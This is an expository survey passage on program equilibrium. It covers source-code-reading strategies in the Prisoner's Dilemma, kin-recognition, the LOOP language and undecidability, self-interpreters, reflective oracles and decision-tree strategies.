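In the fighting game, the players could plan for player 1 to fight alone if the fractional part of r1 + r2 is below 0.5, and for player 2 to fight alone otherwise. If r1 = 0.7 and r2 = 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and its fractional part is 0.3, so player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes.

Neither player can bias this lottery. If player 2 picks r2 uniformly at random, the result is uniform whatever r1 is, because adding a fixed number and dropping the whole part only shifts the values around a circle. Kalai and colleagues call this a jointly controlled lottery. Each player earns 5 on average, and a player who chooses a different plan faces the fallback action and gets at most 2. In every two-player game with finitely many actions, the same construction can achieve every individually rational payoff that correlated strategies can produce.

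Devices can't randomise, but some fallback punishments only work if they are unpredictable. In another of the paper's games, a punisher who mixes equally between two styles of fighting holds the opponent to 2, but an opponent who knew the style in advance could get 3. The player therefore picks the fallback at random when choosing the device, and the model excludes devices that respond to the opponent's fallback. In a program game with fully visible source code, a deviating program could read the fallback from the text. Tennenholtz's programs avoid this by randomising only when they act.

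Kalai and colleagues add that their method extends to more players and lets punishers coordinate. Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose heads or tails and player 3 guesses a side. Player 3 gets 0 if the other two both choose the side that player 3 did not guess, and 1 otherwise. If players 1 and 2 toss separate coins, player 3 averages 3/4, and no other way of choosing independently can guarantee a lower average. If they share one toss, player 3 averages 1/2. Correlated punishment can therefore lower a threat point, which makes more payoffs individually rational.

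The devices in the main proof use numbers with infinitely many digits, but the paper also gives a finite version in which all probabilities and lottery numbers are multiples of 1/n. Computing the devices' actions then takes time polynomial in log n, which is roughly the number of digits. For the fighting game, n = 2 is enough. Each player picks 1/2 or 1 at random, and player 1 fights alone if the picks match and player 2 fights alone otherwise.

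Fortnow remarks that the same technique would bring correlated payoffs to Tennenholtz's model if players could choose their programs at random. This needs a richer language than the loop-free one, because two programs with the same plan but different lottery numbers have different texts, and a loop-free program can't tell whether an opponent with a different text is following the plan. If it punishes every difference, the lottery fails whenever the numbers differ. If it relinquishes whenever the texts differ, as the plan requires of player 1, then player 2 can submit a program that always fights and earn 10 every time.

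## Recognising programs that are not exact copies

A program in a general-purpose language can do more than check whether its opponent's source code is identical to its own. It can quote other programs, ignore comments or compare only part of the text, so it can cooperate with some opponents that are not exact copies.

Work on such programs began before Tennenholtz. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credits the starting point to the game theorist Ken Binmore's suggestion of studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a text, so anyone who sees a program's number can recover its source code. Barasz and colleagues point out that Binmore himself regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

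Howard wanted to examine Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that two rational players in the same situation will reach the same decision. On this argument, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are the only possible outcomes, so each player should cooperate. It is hard to say how a person could know that another person reasons the same way, but a program can read its opponent's text. In a note added just before printing, Howard reports that McAfee had independently found the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the earliest cooperative program equilibrium for the Prisoner's Dilemma appears in Howard's and McAfee's papers, and later in Rubinstein's and Tennenholtz's work.

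### A text that recognises itself

Howard's program, MIRROR, follows CliqueBot's rule. Unlike MirrorBot, it never runs its opponent. It receives only the opponent's text, so it has to recognise a copy of itself without access to its own text.

The first version is in English. It consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. In outline, they are:

1. Check that the opponent's text begins with the passage quoted below.
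2. Check that the rest of the opponent's text is the same passage in quotation marks.
3. If both checks succeed, report "same". Otherwise, report "different".

The only text that passes both checks is the quoted passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks, which is the algorithm's own text. A quine builds a full copy of its own text, but this algorithm needs only the quoted half, which it uses twice.

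The second version is a BASIC program of 37 lines, numbered in tens. Lines 10 to 180 are the instructions, lines 190 to 360 store the same 18 lines as data, and line 370 marks the end. The program reads its opponent one line at a time and goes through the stored data twice. On the first pass, it compares the opponent's first 18 lines with the stored lines. On the second, it adds the word DATA in front of each stored line and compares the results with the opponent's next 18 lines. It stops at the first difference and never reads more than 37 lines, so it always halts.

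Howard then imagines a tournament in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Five MIRRORs and five DefectBots each play one game against each of the other nine players. Every opponent defects against a DefectBot, so it earns 9 points. A MIRROR earns 2 from each of the other four MIRRORs and 1 from each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13. With our payoffs, the totals would be 9 and 17. A MIRROR needs at least one other MIRROR to gain this advantage, since a single MIRROR among DefectBots earns exactly what they do.

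In Robert Axelrod's earlier tournaments, programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and a program by J. Graaskamp tried to recognise its twin from the other player's first 56 moves. A single game has no earlier moves to observe, so MIRROR can use only the other program's text.

### Comparing only part of a program

Like any CliqueBot, MIRROR defects against a version of itself with extra spaces. Howard sees a real problem in getting a program to cooperate with a wider range of opponents without letting others exploit it.

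One suggestion is to compare only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs could then cooperate even if they differed in every other respect. Howard also uses this idea to answer the objection that two identical programs are one individual, who has no opponent and so no dilemma.

A program can contain the right subroutine and never use it. It might first run some program a on an input x and call the subroutine only if that run finishes, so a general test for whether a program uses its subroutine would solve the halting problem. The rules could avoid this by reserving a fixed place for the subroutine and running only the code there. But then the rest of the text would have no effect on the game. The subroutine would in effect be the whole program, and players would again have to agree on its exact wording.

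A similar problem arises in biology with the green-beard effect, in which a gene gives its carriers a visible label and makes them altruistic towards anyone with that label. A mutant that has the label but not the altruism can exploit the altruists, much as the winner of the 2014 tournament exploited programs that searched for cooperative-looking words. MIRROR is safe from such mutants because, as Howard notes, its label is the gene itself.

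### Programs that recognise each other but not themselves

Howard also mentions a pair of programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other but not with their own copies. One way to write them is to give both the same text except for one digit near the start, which is 1 in P and 2 in Q. Each program then does the following:

1. Build its own text, as a quine does.
2. In that text, change the digit from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1.
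3. Cooperate if the opponent's text equals the result, and defect otherwise.

P against Q is a program equilibrium for the same reason that two CliqueBots are. P against P is not an equilibrium, because both programs defect and either player could raise their payoff from 1 to 3 by switching to Q. Howard compares the pairing of P and Q to symbiosis, in which the partners need not be related.

No loop-free program can behave like P, because it would have to treat one particular text other than its own differently from the rest. In a general-purpose language, the method also works for larger groups. For example, a hundred programs could differ only in a number from 1 to 100, and each could accept any text that differs from its own only in that number.

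A program can also carry an explicit list of acceptable opponents. Barasz and colleagues consider this a workaround for CliqueBot's narrowness, since someone has to choose the members in advance and the program itself does not determine which opponents deserve cooperation. Whoever writes the list must also make sure that every program on it will cooperate in return.

### Why a program cannot test for identical behaviour

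In *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, Nakayama uses computability theory to find the limits of recognition. Nakayama starts with the self-recognising program, which is CliqueBot with an explicit requirement to answer every text, including the texts of programs that never halt.

A more generous program would cooperate with every opponent that computes the same function as it does. Two programs compute the same function if, on every input, they either give the same output or both fail to halt. But by Rice's theorem, no program can test for this.

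Suppose that p always halts and cooperates with exactly those programs that compute the same function as p. As in the earlier proof, take a program that runs some program a on an input x and then does what p would do. This program computes the same function as p exactly when a halts on x, so p's reply to it would solve the halting problem.

The idea fails even if we admit only programs that always halt. Take the earlier program that runs a on x for a number of steps set by the length of its opponent's text. We can adapt it to play what p would play unless a finishes within those steps, in which case it plays the opposite. The adapted program computes the same function as p exactly when a never halts on x, so we could again use p's reply to decide whether a halts on x.

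### Kinship through padding

Nakayama therefore replaces "computes the same function" with a narrower relation that a program can check. The construction uses padding, which adds redundant instructions from a finite set M, such as two different commands that do nothing, to the end of a program. This changes the program's text but not its behaviour. If M contains two instructions, a program has 2^n versions with n additions.

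Call two programs kin if they become identical after we remove all the redundant instructions from their ends. This relation has the properties that a recogniser needs:

- It is decidable, because each text is finite and removing its padding takes finitely many steps.
- It is an equivalence relation: every program is kin to itself, kinship runs both ways, and two programs that are both kin to a third are kin to each other.
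- Kin always compute the same function, because they differ only in instructions that have no effect.

If M is empty, kinship is just equality of texts.

Nakayama describes the test as a search for a common predecessor, a program that can be padded to produce both texts. Padding a program increases its Gödel number, so the search only has to cover numbers up to the smaller of the two programs' numbers. In a later paper, *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Nakayama keeps this search but allows other kinds of descent. A program's descendants must compute the same function as it does, an algorithm must be able to recognise them, and their Gödel numbers must never be smaller than their ancestor's. If two programs share a descendant, all the descendants of one must also be descendants of the other, which ensures that kin of kin count as kin.

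A kin-recogniser is a program that cooperates with its own kin and defects against everyone else. To prove that one exists, take the following program t, which has two inputs u and q:

1. Remove the padding from the ends of u and q.
2. Cooperate if the remaining texts are equal, and defect otherwise.

By the recursion theorem, there is a program p whose response to any text q is the same as t's response when given both p's own text and q. This p cooperates with exactly its own kin, so it is a kin-recogniser.

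Every program in p's family is also a kin-recogniser. If q is kin to p, it computes the same function as p, so it cooperates with exactly p's kin, which are also q's kin. All the programs in this infinite family therefore cooperate with one another, whereas CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No program can exploit a member of the family, because members cooperate only with programs that cooperate in return.

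### Families in an evolving population

Howard and Nakayama ask what would happen if programs that earned more points became more common. The usual test is whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if it is a best reply to itself and, whenever another strategy T does as well against S as S does, S does better against T than T does against itself.

DefectBot fails this test. Both programs earn 1 against DefectBot, but against CliqueBot, another CliqueBot earns 3 and DefectBot earns only 1. A few CliqueBots can therefore spread among DefectBots as long as they sometimes meet one another. The reverse cannot happen, because DefectBots would earn 1 in a population that earns 3.

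A single kin-recogniser is not evolutionarily stable in this sense, because its padded relatives do just as well. Nakayama therefore applies the test to the family as a whole. Any outsider earns at most 1 against a member, so the family is stable, as is every other family of kin-recognisers. Stability helps to explain why cooperation could survive once it was common, but players cannot use it to choose between families, and members of different families defect against each other.

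### Programs that sacrifice themselves

For every kin-recogniser p, there is a program z that computes the same function as p but is not its kin. The set of programs that compute the same function as p is undecidable, while the set of p's kin is decidable, so the two sets cannot be equal. Since every kin of p computes the same function as p, there must be at least one program z that computes that function but fails p's kinship test.

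Since z computes the same function as p, it cooperates with all of p's kin. They defect against z because it is not one of them. Two copies of z defect against each other as well, since z responds to its own text as p would. The payoffs are:

| | p or its kin | z |
|---|---|---|
| **p or its kin** | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |
| **z** | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |

The program z, which Nakayama calls altruistic, can arise from a small editing mistake. Suppose a kin-recogniser rebuilds its own text from a stored copy, and a programmer adds a redundant instruction at the beginning instead of the end. The edited program still rebuilds the *original* text and cooperates with the original's kin. But the kinship test only removes padding from the end, so the original does not recognise the edited program as kin. The same problem can occur if a programmer adds a comment to a quine-style CliqueBot and forgets to update the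 stored copy. The edited program then cooperates with the original and earns 0. In Tennenholtz's language, the keyword MY PROGRAM would refer to the edited text, so both programs would defect.

Nakayama adds that self-sacrificing programs of this kind should exist for every decidable equivalence relation. This is true only if related programs compute the same function. For example, if all programs count as related, the recogniser is CooperateBot, and no unrelated program exists to serve as z.

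### No test for all kin-recognisers

Members of different families might do better if a program could recognise every kin-recogniser, whatever its family. Nakayama concludes from Rice's theorem that this is impossible. The conclusion is correct, but it does not follow directly from Rice's theorem, because being a kin-recogniser is not a behavioural property. The programs p and z compute the same function, but only p is a kin-recogniser, because z defects against its own copy.

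The recursion theorem fills the gap. Suppose a test could always tell whether a text is a kin-recogniser. Write a program e that applies this test to its own text and then acts on the result:

- If the test reports that e is a kin-recogniser, e defects against everyone. It then defects against its own kin, so it is not a kin-recogniser.
- If the test reports that e is not a kin-recogniser, e cooperates with exactly its own kin. It is then a kin-recogniser.

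The test is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

Even if such a test existed, it would be of limited use. A program that used it to cooperate with every kin-recogniser could belong to at most one family, so members of every other family would defect against it and earn 4 while it earned 0. Programs from different families can cooperate only if both use a wider relation, so their programmers have to agree on one.

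### The limit for every program that always answers

Nakayama proves a general lemma that covers all these recognisers. For every decidable relation between texts, there is a program that cooperates with exactly those opponents that stand in that relation to it. For example, a program can cooperate with exactly those opponents whose text matches its own apart from comments, or exactly those whose text is longer than its own. Conversely, if a program always answers, then whether it cooperates with a given text is decidable, because we can run the program on that text and see the result. Programs that always answer can therefore sort opponents by any decidable relation, but not by an undecidable one.

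Not every such relation is useful, since a program that cooperates with longer opponents will cooperate with a long DefectBot. Requiring related programs to behave identically removes this danger for a recogniser that cooperates with itself. But the relation will then always miss some programs that behave identically, even if a designer keeps widening it, for example by adding another redundant instruction to M.

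A short argument shows that every program that always answers faces this choice, whether or not its author had kinship in mind. Let p be any such program, and use the recursion theorem to write a program y that works as follows:

1. Run p on y's own text. This run always finishes.
2. If p cooperates, defect.
3. If p defects, respond to the actual opponent as p would.

If p cooperates with y, then y defects against everyone, including p, so p is exploitable. If p defects against y, then y computes the same function as p. An unexploitable program that always answers must therefore defect against at least one program that behaves exactly as it does. If it also cooperates with its own copies, that other program cooperates with it and earns 0.

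The argument does not depend on how p reaches its decision, so it also applies to programs that reason about their opponents instead of comparing texts. FairBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, can recognise versions of itself written in other programming languages. But if FairBot limits its search so that it always reaches a decision, and its proofs are reliable, it will still defect against some program that behaves exactly as it does.

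## Languages with bounded loops

A program needs a loop to strip the padding from an opponent's program or compare that program with a quoted text, because it has to go through a text of unknown length. Tennenholtz leaves loops out so that every program halts, but a language can also guarantee halting with a milder restriction, by allowing only loops whose number of rounds the computer fixes before the first round starts. Meyer and Ritchie defined such a language, now called LOOP, in *The complexity of loop programs* in 1967.

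### The LOOP language

A LOOP program works with registers, each of which holds a whole number that is never negative.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `X = 0` | Sets X to zero |
| `X = X + 1` | Adds one to X |
| `X = Y` | Copies the number in Y into X |
| `LOOP X` ... `END` | Runs the commands in between x times, where x is the number in X when the loop starts |

Changing X inside the loop does not change the number of rounds. Meyer and Ritchie illustrate this with a program that doubles X:

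```
LOOP X
X = X + 1
END
```

If X starts at 5, the loop runs five times and X ends at 10. If the computer checked X again after each round, the loop would never end.

To use LOOP in a program game, we need to encode the opponent's text as input. We can number the available characters from 1 to 127 and read the text as a number n in base 128. The program starts with n in register N and zero in all its other registers. When it finishes, it defects if register F contains 0 and cooperates otherwise. F always contains some number, so every program whose LOOPs and ENDs match chooses an action against every opponent.

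The proof that every LOOP program halts adds one step to the induction for loop-free programs. Suppose P halts whatever numbers the registers contain. Then `LOOP X P END` also halts, because it runs P a fixed number of times and each run halts.

A loop-free program never executes more commands than it contains, but a LOOP program can execute far more. Meyer and Ritchie bound the running time with a sequence of functions. The function f₁ doubles a positive number, f₂(x) is 2 to the power x, and f₃(x) is a tower of x twos, so f₃(4) is 65,536. In general, fₙ₊₁(x) is the result of applying fₙ x times, starting from 1. If a program contains k commands and its loops are nested at most n deep, its running time is at most the result of applying fₙ k times to its largest input.

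These guarantees have little practical value. Meyer and Ritchie remark that a program whose running time needs a bound as large as f₇ might as well contain an infinite loop, since it would outlast the Milky Way on any input larger than two. We also give the program its opponent's source code as a single number N, which is around 10⁴² for a text of only 20 characters, so even one loop over N would take too long. Giving it the text's length and individual characters instead would avoid this problem without changing which questions are decidable.

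### What LOOP programs can do with a text

Meyer and Ritchie prove that LOOP programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions. These are the functions that we can build from constants, the operation of adding one and the selection of one input from several, by substituting functions into each other and by primitive recursion. Primitive recursion defines a function f from two functions g and h that we already have:

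- f(x, 0) = g(x)
- f(x, y + 1) = h(x, y, f(x, y))

In LOOP, this means computing g once and then running h in a loop y times. Addition, multiplication, powers and the x-th prime number are all primitive recursive.

Taking a text apart only requires division and remainders. The following program halves X, for example:

```
A = 0
B = 0
LOOP X
C = A
A = B
B = C
B = B + 1
END
```

The loop increases A and B alternately, so A ends up as half of X, rounded down. A similar loop that cycles through 128 registers divides by 128. The quotient is the opponent's text without its last character, and the remainder is that character. A program can repeat this to search the text, remove comments or padding, or compare the text with a quotation. More generally, LOOP can express every textual test whose running time some LOOP program can bound in advance.

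LOOP programs can also obtain their own text, though the language has no keyword for it. The construction uses an operation s that fixes the first input of a two-input program. Given the text of a program a and a number b, s(a, b) is the text of a one-input program that sets a's first input to b and then runs a. Beck, in *Zur Entscheidbarkeit der funktionalen Äquivalenz*, does this by inserting `X = 0` followed by b copies of `X = X + 1`. Producing this text is itself a task for a LOOP program. For any two-input LOOP program t, we can now proceed as follows:

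1. Write a LOOP program d that, on inputs v and q, computes s(v, v) and then runs t on the result and q.
2. Let p = s(d, d).

On input q, p runs d on d and q, and d then runs t on s(d, d) and q. Since s(d, d) is p's own text, p returns the same output on q as t does on p's text and q. This is the recursion theorem for LOOP. It lets us write CliqueBot and Nakayama's kin-recognisers in a language where every program halts.

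### Behaviour that no algorithm can decide

LOOP programs can also simulate other machines for a limited time. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. Fix a Turing machine M that starts on an empty tape, and consider a program that we can call TimerBot:

1. Read the opponent's text as a number n.
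2. Simulate M for n steps.
3. Defect if M has stopped by then, and cooperate otherwise.

TimerBot is a LOOP program. If the tape has two symbols, 0 and 1, one register can hold the tape to the left of M's position as a binary number, and another can hold the rest. Moving along the tape means doubling one number and halving the other. Each step of M therefore needs only a fixed block of commands, and `LOOP N` repeats this block n times. Two levels of loops are enough, one to count the steps and one for the arithmetic inside each step.

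TimerBot is a LOOP version of the earlier program that ran M on x for as many steps as its opponent's text has characters. It cooperates with everyone exactly when M never stops on x, so no algorithm can decide which LOOP programs cooperate with everyone.

The same device shows that players cannot always determine whether their own programs are safe. We can write a CliqueBot that simulates M for n steps when its opponent's text differs from its own, and cooperates if M has stopped. If M never stops, this program behaves like an ordinary CliqueBot and is unexploitable. If M stops, the program cooperates with every sufficiently long DefectBot. So no algorithm can decide which LOOP programs are unexploitable, though we can prove that many particular programs are, including CliqueBot.

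The table compares the three kinds of language.

| Question | Loop-free | LOOP | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this program halt against every opponent? | Always yes | Always yes | Undecidable |
| What is the outcome of this match? | Decidable | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Do these two programs act alike against every opponent? | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Does this program cooperate with everyone? | Decidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

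LOOP and general-purpose languages differ in a way that the last two rows don't show. If a LOOP program defects against some opponent, we can find this out by running it against each possible opponent in turn until it defects, because every run ends. If two LOOP programs differ in behaviour, the same search will eventually find an opponent that they treat differently. In a general-purpose language, a program may fail to cooperate because it never answers, and no procedure can confirm every such failure.

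Even in LOOP, these searches never confirm a positive answer. However many opponents TimerBot has cooperated with, M might stop one step later.

### How deeply the loops are nested

Whether equivalence is decidable depends on how deeply loops can be nested. Tsichritzis (1970), in *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs*, gave an algorithm for programs without nested loops and showed that none exists once loops can be nested two deep. TimerBot shows why no algorithm works for two levels. Hunt, Constable and Sahni (1980), in *On the Computational Complexity of Program Scheme Equivalence*, found that the problem for unnested loops is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

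Programs without nested loops are easier to analyse because they do only very simple arithmetic. Each such program has a number K such that its response to any sufficiently large input n depends only on the remainder when n is divided by K. The program can therefore recognise the last few characters of a long text encoded as a number, for example, but it cannot search the whole text for a word.

Small additions to the language can make equivalence undecidable. Beck adds a command that subtracts one, stopping at zero, and shows that equivalence remains decidable for unnested loops. The proof translates each program into Presburger arithmetic, a theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, in which an algorithm can decide every statement. But if the language also has the command `X = Y + Z`, equivalence becomes undecidable. A single loop can then multiply by repeated addition,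 so a program can calculate the values of two polynomials and check whether they are equal. Deciding whether they are equal for some input means deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do this in general.

Beck also describes an odd language that can express every primitive recursive function and yet has decidable equivalence. Its programs are numbers, which get their meanings as follows:

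1. List all the usual definitions of primitive recursive functions in order of size.
2. For each definition, search for inputs on which it differs from each earlier definition. If the search succeeds for all of them, add the definition to a second list.
3. Let program k compute the k-th function on the second list.

The searches run in parallel, so one that never ends does not block the others. Every function appears exactly once on the second list, so two programs are equivalent only if they have the same number.

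The undecidability of equivalence for LOOP therefore depends on how its programs represent functions. Beck calls such languages somewhat pathological and excludes them by requiring an algorithm like s, which fixes one input of a program. Ordinary languages have one, and the construction that gives a LOOP program its own text depends on it.

### Why no program in the language can predict all the others

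A referee can find the outcome of any match between LOOP programs by running them, but a player cannot submit a LOOP program that does this for every match.

Suppose there were a LOOP program PREDICT that took any two LOOP programs p and q and correctly reported p's action against q. A player could then write ReverseBot:

1. Make a second copy of the opponent's text q.
2. Run PREDICT on the pair (q, q) to find out what q does against its own copy.
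3. Play the other action.

ReverseBot is a LOOP program, so it halts against every opponent. When ReverseBot plays against its own copy, PREDICT outputs what ReverseBot does in that match, and ReverseBot does the opposite. This is a contradiction, so PREDICT cannot exist.

The same proof works for any language in which every program halts, a program can use its input twice and a program can reverse an answer. *Instruction sequence processing operators* (2009) proves a version of this result for programs written as plain sequences of instructions. It shows that an interpreter that always terminates cannot belong to the language it interprets if that language has an operation for duplicating input, which is the second condition. General-purpose languages avoid the contradiction because their programs don't have to halt. In such a language, PREDICT can run p on q, and ReverseBot runs forever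 against its own copy.

A stronger language still cannot define its own interpreter if every program in it halts. System T, which Kurt Gödel introduced in 1958, extends primitive recursion so that a loop can build up functions as well as numbers. It can define Ackermann's function, which grows too fast for any LOOP program to compute. But the textbook chapter *System T of Higher-Order Recursion* uses the same diagonal argument to prove that System T cannot define its own interpreter, and calls the trade-off between guaranteed halting and self-interpretation inescapable.

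A LOOP program can still predict many others. Given the text of a program with loops at most n deep, a program with deeper loops can calculate Meyer and Ritchie's time bound and then simulate the first program for that many steps, which is always enough for it to finish. If the rules allowed one player deeper loops than the other, the player with deeper loops could predict the other, but not the other way round. Two players with the same limit cannot both have this advantage.

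Another option is to supply the time limit from outside. *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose* (Greg Brown, 2024) constructs a System T program that evaluates any System T program when given enough fuel, or steps of computation. No System T program can calculate enough fuel for every program from its text, because combining it with the evaluator would produce a System T interpreter, written in System T, that needs no fuel, which is impossible. A program in such a language can therefore simulate its opponent for a chosen number of steps, but it has no way to choose a number that is large enough for every opponent.

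### Self-interpreters in typed languages

*Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) presents a self-interpreter for System F-omega, a typed language in which every program halts. Many computer scientists had taken the diagonal argument to mean that no language whose programs all halt could have a self-interpreter. A type specifies the kind of input a program accepts and the kind of output it returns, and a type checker rejects programs that combine mismatched types.

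Brown and Palsberg represent each program as data whose type reflects the program's type, rather than as plain text, and their interpreter turns this data back into the program. To write ReverseBot, a programmer would have to use the same data both as the program to run and as that program's input. The type checker does not in general allow this, so the contradiction does not arise.

The result also depends on a rather weak definition of a self-interpreter. Under this definition, a program's representation must have no computation left to carry out, and different programs must have different representations (Ding and Zhang, 2024, *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*). Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, noticed that almost any language in which every program halts has such a self-interpreter, provided the language can handle numbers and pairs.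 He admits to abusing the definition and notes that Brown and Palsberg's interpreter has a useful structure that his own lacks. He concludes that the field needs a better definition.

*Typed Self-Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions* (Brown and Palsberg, 2017) distinguishes a self-recogniser, which recovers a program from its representation, from a self-evaluator, which carries out the program's computation on the representation. Brown and Palsberg's 2016 interpreter is a self-recogniser. The 2017 self-evaluator uses a language with recursive types, which generally allow programs that never halt.

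Brown and Palsberg's result does not provide the missing predictor for program games, because a program in such a game receives its opponent's source code as a string. Ding and Zhang consider an interpreter that receives every program as a string encoded by a number and checks the types itself. A badly typed program then produces an error message, and the type checker no longer prevents anyone from writing the diagonal program. If the language also has an operation that joins the code of a program to the code of its input, the original contradiction returns, so F-omega cannot contain such an interpreter.

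### Reflective oracles

ReverseBot can only contradict a definite prediction. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use randomness to avoid this. They introduce the problem with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ.

Suppose both players are deterministic programs that correctly predict each other and choose the best reply. If the first plays heads, the second predicts this and plays tails. But then the first predicts tails and plays tails, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. Assuming that the first plays tails leads to a similar contradiction, so two such programs cannot exist.

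An oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question of a certain kind in one step, even if no algorithm can answer them all. An oracle for the halting problem would not help here, because it could predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that use the oracle themselves.

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that have access to the same oracle. A question consists of a program M and a fraction r, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than r. If M always halts with 0 or 1, the oracle must follow these rules:

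- If the probability is greater than r, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than r, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly r, it may answer at random, with any probability of yes.

A "liar" program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 1/2, then 1 − x would be above 1/2, so the oracle would always have to answer yes, which would make x equal to 1. If x were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no, which would make x equal to 0. The only consistent value is therefore x = 1/2, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes.

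Matching Pennies works the same way. The first player asks whether the second plays heads with probability greater than 1/2, and plays heads if so. The second asks the same question about the first, and plays tails if so. If either player were more likely to choose one side, the oracle's rules would lead to the earlier contradiction. Both must therefore play heads with probability exactly 1/2, the game's only Nash equilibrium.

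Fallenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their agents use the oracle to choose the action with the highest expected payoff, treating the other players' behaviour as fixed. Such agents always play a Nash equilibrium of the base game, and every equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they therefore both defect, even though they predict each other accurately.

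A version of MirrorBot could instead ask the same oracle whether its opponent cooperates with probability greater than 1/2, and cooperate if the oracle answers yes. Two of these programs no longer run forever, since each asks only one question. But mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the rules, so the outcome depends on which reflective oracle the players have. Even if the oracle selects cooperation, the pair is not in equilibrium. A player could switch to a program that cooperates with probability 0.51. The other player's MirrorBot would still always cooperate, and the player who switched would earn 0.51 × 3 + 0.49 × 4 = 3.49 on average, rather than 3.

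No ordinary program can serve as a reflective oracle, even if it can toss coins. If a program P could, another program Q could use P's source code to estimate how likely P was to answer yes to a question about Q. Q could then output 0 if yes was likely and 1 otherwise, without any randomness, which would make P's answer wrong. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, show that a reflective oracle can still be limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm can produce approximations that converge to the oracle's answer probabilities, but without ever indicating how close they are.

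Wyeth and colleagues use such an oracle to build a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies in the class the others use. All the players must use the same oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies a related predictor for sequences of bits. The predictor belongs to the class of random processes that it predicts, and on any sequence its total error exceeds that of any other predictor in the class by at most a constant that depends on the other predictor. Its forecasts are probabilities, and a process in the class can use them to produce its next bit.

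## Finite strategies with conditions on each other's behaviour

Checking conditions on an opponent's behaviour doesn't always require an oracle. *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach* (Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge, 2013) keeps the condition "I cooperate if you do" but restricts the language so that a computer can check it. Players submit finite decision trees whose conditions refer to the players' actions, not their source code.

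The approach borrows from model checking, a method for verifying hardware and software. A model checker takes a system with finitely many states and a formula about its behaviour over time, and determines whether the system satisfies the formula. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because the trees can't express arbitrary computations.

### Decision trees and their conditions

Each node of a tree has an action, and the root's action is "null" because nobody has moved yet. Every node except the last ones has two branches, each with a condition called a guard. The second guard is the negation of the first, so a branching point works like an if-then-else command. For the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a tree has a single branching point: "if G, cooperate; otherwise, defect". Each additional round of a game adds a level of branches.

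A guard consists of statements about particular players' moves, which the writer can combine with "not", "and" and "or". Each statement is written in a temporal logic, which has operators for earlier and later times.

| Expression | Meaning at a given step |
|---|---|
| does a | The player's action at this step is a |
| next φ | φ holds one step later |
| previous φ | φ held one step earlier |
| eventually φ | φ holds now or at some later step |
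| once φ | φ holds now or held at some earlier step |

The computer evaluates a guard at the node where the branch begins, before the move the guard controls, so the opponent's simultaneous move counts as "next". Player 1 therefore writes "I cooperate if you do" as `2: next does C`. In a repeated game, tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Its guard for cooperating is "this is the start, or `2: does C`". Guards can also refer to later rounds and to the player's own moves.

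### Stable outcomes

An outcome consists of one path through each player's tree, from the root to a last node. It is stable if every guard along every chosen path is true of the whole outcome. The term "stable" comes from the 2010 version of the paper; the journal version uses "coherent" and notes that the definition ignores payoffs. For example, CooperateBot is the tree whose guard is always true, and DefectBot is the tree whose guard is always false. Their only stable outcome pays CooperateBot 0 and DefectBot 4.

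The definition avoids the simulation regress because nobody runs one strategy inside another. Someone proposes a complete outcome, and the computer checks it. Suppose both players submit "I cooperate if you do". There are four outcomes to check:

| Proposed moves | Player 1's tree requires | Player 2's tree requires | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | C | C | Yes |
| C, D | D | C | No |
| D, C | C | D | No |
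| D, D | D | D | Yes |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. In a stable outcome, a player with this tree never cooperates with a defector, so the tree is unexploitable.

Rewording a guard without changing its meaning doesn't change which outcomes are stable. Player 2 could write "it is not true that player 1 doesn't cooperate", and the same two outcomes would be stable, whereas two differently worded CliqueBots defect against each other. In the one-shot game, a guard's effect depends only on whether it is true or false in each of the four outcomes. Only 2^4 = 16 guards therefore differ in effect, so anyone can answer a question about all possible opponents by checking all 16.

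### Pairs with no stable outcome

Now suppose player 1 submits "I cooperate if you do" and player 2 submits "I cooperate if you defect". If player 1 cooperates, player 2 must defect, but then player 1 must defect too. If player 1 defects, player 2 must cooperate, but then player 1 must cooperate too. No outcome is stable. Kalai and colleagues give a commercial example in which two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50, so no pair of prices fits both advertisements.

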